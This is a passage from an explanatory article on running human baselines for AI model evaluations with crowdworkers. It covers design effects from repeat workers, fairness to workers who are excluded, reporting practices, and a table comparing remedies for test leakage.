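Here m is the number of answers per worker and ρ is the correlation between two answers by the same worker. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. When some workers answer far more than others, m is the sum of the squares of each worker's answer count, divided by the total number of answers.

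For example, suppose that 120 workers give 1,000 ratings and ρ is 0.1. Twenty of them give 40 ratings each and the other 100 give two each, so

m = (20 × 40² + 100 × 2²) / 1,000 = 32.4

The design effect is 1 + 31.4 × 0.1 = 4.14, so the 1,000 ratings give about as much information as 242 independent ones. A researcher who treated every rating as independent would report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be. If the same 120 people had shared the work equally, the effective sample size would have been about 577.

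The researcher could also average each worker's ratings, then average the results across workers. In this example, the effective sample size would rise slightly to about 251, and the 20 busiest workers would have 17% of the influence on the score instead of 80%. But neither method removes leakage. If leakage makes the score 5 points too high, even a correctly calculated margin of error will be centered on the wrong value.

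### Fairness to excluded workers

Filters that exclude busy workers do the most harm to those who depend on the platform. Kauffman started working on Mechanical Turk in 2015, after an illness that required working from home, and relied on it as a full-time job. Many other workers were carers, single parents or people with disabilities who had trouble finding ordinary employment. A quota is better for these workers than a ban because it keeps some places for them.

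An exclusion list is easier to justify because it bars workers from only one test. A requester who wants to keep good workers can also offer them other tasks, such as checking new questions for mistakes before a different group takes the test.

According to Prolific's *Promoting Participant wellbeing and engagement*, the platform shows studies only to eligible people and doesn't allow researchers to screen participants out partway through, so requesters there have to exclude returning workers before the study starts. If a returning worker gets past the filter, the requester should pay them and leave their answers out of the analysis. Rejecting the work would punish the worker for the requester's mistake, and on a platform with approval ratings it could also make it harder for them to get future work.

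### What to report

Researchers often don't report whether they did anything about returning workers. The researchers who pooled their records from 132 batches also checked 132 published papers that used Mechanical Turk. Only five of the papers reported doing anything about repeated participation.

More recent guidance on human baselines recommends much more detail. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines for AI models and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that a model outperforms people. It includes a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline.

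To let readers judge the risk of leakage, an evaluation should report at least the following:

- the number of different people as well as the number of sessions or answers
- the share of answers from the busiest 1% and 10% of workers
- how many people had taken part before, and how the researchers know
- whether workers saw the right answers or earned a bonus for good scores
- whether any hidden items had appeared in an earlier test
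- the result for newcomers alone, if returning workers took part

An evaluator could report most of this in two sentences: "The 310 participants completed 400 sessions, and the busiest 10% gave 27% of the ratings. Sixty participants had taken part in an earlier test with different items, and the system scored 64 with everyone and 61 with newcomers."

The table shows how far each remedy deals with the two kinds of leakage.

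| Remedy | Item leakage | Leakage of the AI's habits | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion list | Stops returning workers, but not answers shared online | Stops knowledge from earlier sessions, but not from everyday use | Uses up newcomers |
| Waiting | Reduces it slowly | Reduces it slowly | About 23 months to replace 90% of the pool |
| Cap on sessions | Limits it | Limits it | Needs more people |
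| Quota for the busiest workers, or excluding them | Reduces it | Reduces it | Changes who takes part |
| Larger or slower batches | Probably reduces it a little | Probably reduces it a little | Takes longer |
| Identity checks | Stop some people returning with a second account | Stop some people returning with a second account | Can exclude people who share a home or computer |
| New or rotated items | Stop or greatly reduce it | No effect | New items cost money and vary in difficulty |
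| Random assignment | Protects comparisons, but not the scores themselves | Protects comparisons if the systems are equally easy to learn | Old versions need retesting |
| Practice for everyone | No effect | Narrows the gap between newcomers and returning workers | Takes time, and the score may no longer describe first use |
| Recording exposure and modelling worker effects | Can correct for it | Can correct for it | Needs good records and some newcomers |
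| Design effect | Corrects the margin of error only | Corrects the margin of error only | Leaves the score itself unchanged |
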